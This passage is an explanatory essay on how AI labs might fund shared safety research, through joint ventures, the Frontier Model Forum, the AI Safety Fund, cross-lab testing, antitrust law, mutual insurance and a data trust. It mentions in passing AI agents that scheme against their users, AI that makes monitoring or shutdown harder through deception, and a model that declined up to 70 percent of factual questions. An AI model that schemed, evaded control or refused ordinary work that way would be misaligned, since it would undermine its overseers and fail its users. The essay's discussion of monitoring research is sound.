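Labs could also pool their own money. In a research joint venture, companies fund work together instead of using one another's results for free. In the earlier case of a $10 million project worth $6 million to each of five labs, each could agree to pay its $2 million share only if the other four did the same. A lab that refused would get no research, so all five would gain by signing.

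The condition has to be believable, though. If one lab refuses, the other four would still benefit from paying $2.5 million each, and a lab that expects them to go ahead without it will refuse.

### When partners do more research than rivals

Companies in a joint venture might also agree to do less research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) shows when cooperation raises or lowers research. In its model of two firms, each firm's research *x* lowers its own cost per unit by *x* and its rival's by *βx*, where *β* is the share that leaks. The firms always compete for customers, but they can either choose their research separately or agree on the amounts that maximise their joint profit.

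In this model, a firm's sales depend on twice its own cost saving minus its rival's. A unit of research by the rival saves the firm *β* and the rival 1, so it changes the firm's sales in proportion to

2*β* − 1

If *β* is above one half, each firm's research helps the other. Firms that decide separately ignore this benefit, while partners count it and do more research. If *β* is below one half, a firm's research mostly takes customers from the other, so partners agree to do less. The amounts are

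separately: *x* = *D*(2 − *β*)/(*K* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*))

together: *x* = *D*(1 + *β*)/(*K* − (1 + *β*)²)

where *D* is the gap between the most any customer would pay and the cost per unit before research, and *K* is larger when research gets expensive more quickly. The table uses *D* = 100 and *K* = 9.

| Share of research that leaks | Research by each firm, deciding separately | Research by each firm, deciding together |
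|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.6 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 26.3 | 15.9 |
| 50% | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 80% | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| 100% | 14.3 | 40.0 |

When spillovers are large, cooperating on research also brings output closest to the level that is best for society, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin restated in a later correction. Partners can agree to share everything, which raises *β* to 100 percent. Two firms that had leaked nothing would then each go from 28.6 to 40.

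The threshold of one half stays the same with more than two identical firms, but cooperation then has a larger effect in either direction. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008) found a higher threshold when firms compete by setting prices than when they compete by choosing how much to produce.

*Research Joint Ventures* (2022) adds that when competition is soft, a joint venture makes innovation more likely no matter how little of the research leaks to rivals. When competition is moderate or intense, it does so only if enough leaks. Labs compete hard over methods that make a chatbot more reliable, so a joint venture in that area could become an agreement to compete less on reliability. Research that only helps prevent catastrophes doesn't take customers from other labs, and each lab gains a little when its rivals are safer. A joint venture should therefore increase this kind of research even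 if nothing leaks.

### Who would join?

In the voluntary contribution model, five labs with budgets of 100 do 10.9 units of research in total when they decide separately and 50 when they decide together. But if their joint venture publishes its results, each lab would rather stay out and let the others pay.

Some labs may still join. If three of the five form a venture and spend 10 each, the total is 30 and the two outsiders spend nothing. The three are better off than without a venture. If one of them left, the other two would do slightly better by ending the venture, and the total would fall back to 10.9, the level without one, so none of the three gains by leaving. In a venture of four or five, the others would continue if one member left, so a member gains by leaving. The model therefore predicts that three labs will pay and two will free-ride, with almost three times as much research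 as without a venture.

A club could do better by sharing its results only with members. A lab that stayed out would then have only its own 10 to use, while each member of a five-lab club would have 50, so all five would join.

Excluding a lab has a cost, however. In an earlier example, each lab that adopted a safety method cut the expected loss from a disaster by $1 billion, and each lab bore 1 percent of any loss. If a club of four labs withholds the method from a fifth, the four together bear $40 million of the extra expected loss. If the method wins no customers, they gain nothing by withholding it, so once it exists they would do better to give it away. A careless lab that foresees this can refuse to pay and wait to get the method for free.

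A club's threat to withhold a safety method from nonmembers is more believable when the method also improves the product, because a nonmember that used it would take customers from the members. Clubs are therefore best at funding research that labs already have commercial reasons to do. As a compromise, a club could publish its methods but reserve engineering help, early access and a say in choosing projects for members that pay.

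### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest thing to a safety research club is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three conditions for membership: the ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute. The second condition excludes the labs whose models may most need the help. As of May 2026, neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member.

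In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to exchange information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts the exchange to members and to three subjects:

- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and tampering with training data.
- Threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate models.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons and the ability of models to act autonomously.

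The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement mainly covers warnings about misuse and dangerous abilities, so a lab could comply fully without explaining how it trains its models to be honest. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including safety research. It also reports that the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't describe them.

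The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, and it also planned to share tools that are too sensitive to release publicly. Working jailbreaks would help attackers, so a club can have good reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to making outsiders pay.

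Outsiders can form their own exchanges. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to Nvidia, announced plans in August 2026 for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Unless the two groups share findings, each may miss warnings that the other has.

The Frontier Model Forum also produces work that anyone can use. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common scale for how dangerous a jailbreak is, based on what it unlocks and how easy it is to find and use. The Forum is taking public comments until December 21, 2026. The scale should help companies decide which weaknesses to fix first, but it covers attackers, not models that pursue their own aims.

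### A $12 million fund

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have pooled money for research on a small scale. The Forum's AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023. The four founding companies contributed, as did the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum puts the fund at $12 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the cash Anthropic alone had on hand in October 2026.

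The AI Safety Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in late 2025. The second group was chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Most of the projects deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers. But Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and two other projects study how to oversee many interacting agents, which labs have mostly neglected. So the fund pays for some research that its members might not have done themselves.

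Both results that the Frontier Model Forum highlights are about biology. SecureBio built a test of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research, and made it available to safety teams, regulators and academics. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether models would help someone make a bacterial weapon, but was still checking whether it could safely release them. Labs can use such tests to see when a model needs stronger safeguards, but the tests do little to align it.

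Any developer with access to the fund's results can use them without paying. Amazon and Meta are not on the Forum's list of contributors, although they may support its other work. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research, so the fund will soon need new money to continue.

### Testing each other's models

Labs can also contribute work instead of money. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards switched off, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude on most of the tests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions in a factual accuracy test. o3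 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more wrong answers.

An exchange like this limits free-riding because a lab that tests nobody else's models can't expect a test in return. Each company also had its models checked by experts who had not built them and had no reason to judge them favourably. But the two companies tested only models that were already on sale, which is far more limited than a joint research programme. Testing unreleased models would be more useful but would also reveal more to a competitor.

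### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict competition. Joint research is usually legal in the United States. Since 1984, companies that notify the government of a research venture have faced only actual damages, instead of triple damages, if a court finds that the venture broke the law. But partners can also agree to do less. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay the technology, and the carmakers settled the case.

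An agreement between labs to delay a model until it is safer would be legally riskier than joint research, because it withholds a product from customers. Sharing warnings also carries some legal risk. According to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), existing law lets companies share information about cyber threats but has no comparable framework for dangers specific to AI. Google supports the bill. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". The Forum's members have shared some information under current law, so antitrust can't be the only obstacle.

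The bill, S. 5105, is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. As introduced in July 2026, it would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

- Exchanging "information or assistance" about a covered AI security risk, in good faith and only to deal with that risk.
- Agreeing to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if the companies first tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they are addressing and how.

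The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, and their announcement does not mention the second exemption.

The bill does not name alignment research, but some of it would probably qualify for the exemption. The covered risks include AI that makes it much harder for its developer to monitor, control or shut it down, including by deceptive behaviour, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such a danger. "Assistance" includes software, data, staff and other resources, so the exemption covers much more than warnings about threats. Two labs that built a shared test for deceptive models would have a good case for exemption.

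Research that also improves products would be harder to defend. Only an insubstantial part of the cooperation could serve another purpose, and a company that received help would need internal controls to limit other uses. Joint work on learning from human feedback might fail this test. The companies would also have to prove in court that they met the conditions, and the government could still stop cooperation likely to increase the overall risk.

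The bill would not require any lab to contribute. It also would not permit boycotts, so a club that shut out a competitor might still face a lawsuit.

### Insurance that pays for research

A government could instead require labs to join a shared scheme. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, by a researcher at an AI insurance company, proposes requiring the few frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophes, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. They could not use a captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. The government would encourage the labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if they didn't form one.

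A mutual insurer has a reason to fund safety research because fewer accidents mean fewer claims, and it returns any surplus to its members. If every frontier lab has to belong, the labs that use the research also pay for it through their premiums. American nuclear operators set up a similar arrangement after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A company must belong to an industry institute to buy insurance from the operators' mutual. The institute inspects plants, does research and collects good practice, and the mutual uses the inspections to help set premiums.

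The proposal has limits, some of which its author acknowledges. A mutual insurer would probably pay for ways to control untrustworthy agents or test for dangerous capabilities, but not for speculative new designs unrelated to its members' current products. If courts judge labs by the industry's usual standard of care, the insurer may also prefer not to raise that standard, because a higher one would make its members liable more often. Holding labs liable for harm regardless of how careful they were would avoid this problem.

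The insurer would also ignore losses above the amount it covers. An insurer that covers $2 billion would save only $2 million from the method in the earlier example, which saves society $1 billion by making a $1 trillion disaster slightly less likely. Developers outside the scheme, such as foreign labs and companies too small for the requirement, could still use what the mutual published. Members could also free-ride by cutting their own safety research once the mutual had taken over some of the work.

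### A public trust for training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, the 2023 paper that described AI safety as a public good, proposed another way to make developers pay. A national trust would collect training data from the internet and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The trust would also fund or manage the collection of safety data, such as records of which answers people consider harmless, and release that data to everyone without the usual conditions.

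The trust would give away safety data, because it does more good when everyone has it, and charge for licences, which it could withhold. The paper does not earmark the licence fees for safety data, but they could raise far more than labs now pool. At Anthropic's revenue in May 2026, a 0.1% fee would bring in $47 million a year from that company alone.

A developer could avoid the fee by collecting its own data. To catch this, the trust would hide markers in its data and check whether a finished model had learned them. It would also retrace parts of the training to look for data from elsewhere. According to the paper, neither method is fully reliable, and the trust could do little to check a model that a company runs on its own hardware without sharing its weights. AI-generated data would also weaken the trust's bargaining position.

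Foreign developers could use the trust's safety data without paying, and so could the small teams and open-source projects that the trust would not try to monitor. That would be a modest loss, since the trust would publish the data so that more developers could use them. A large lab that trained on its own data but still used the trust's safety data would be a more serious free-rider, because without its fees the trust would have less money to collect more safety data.
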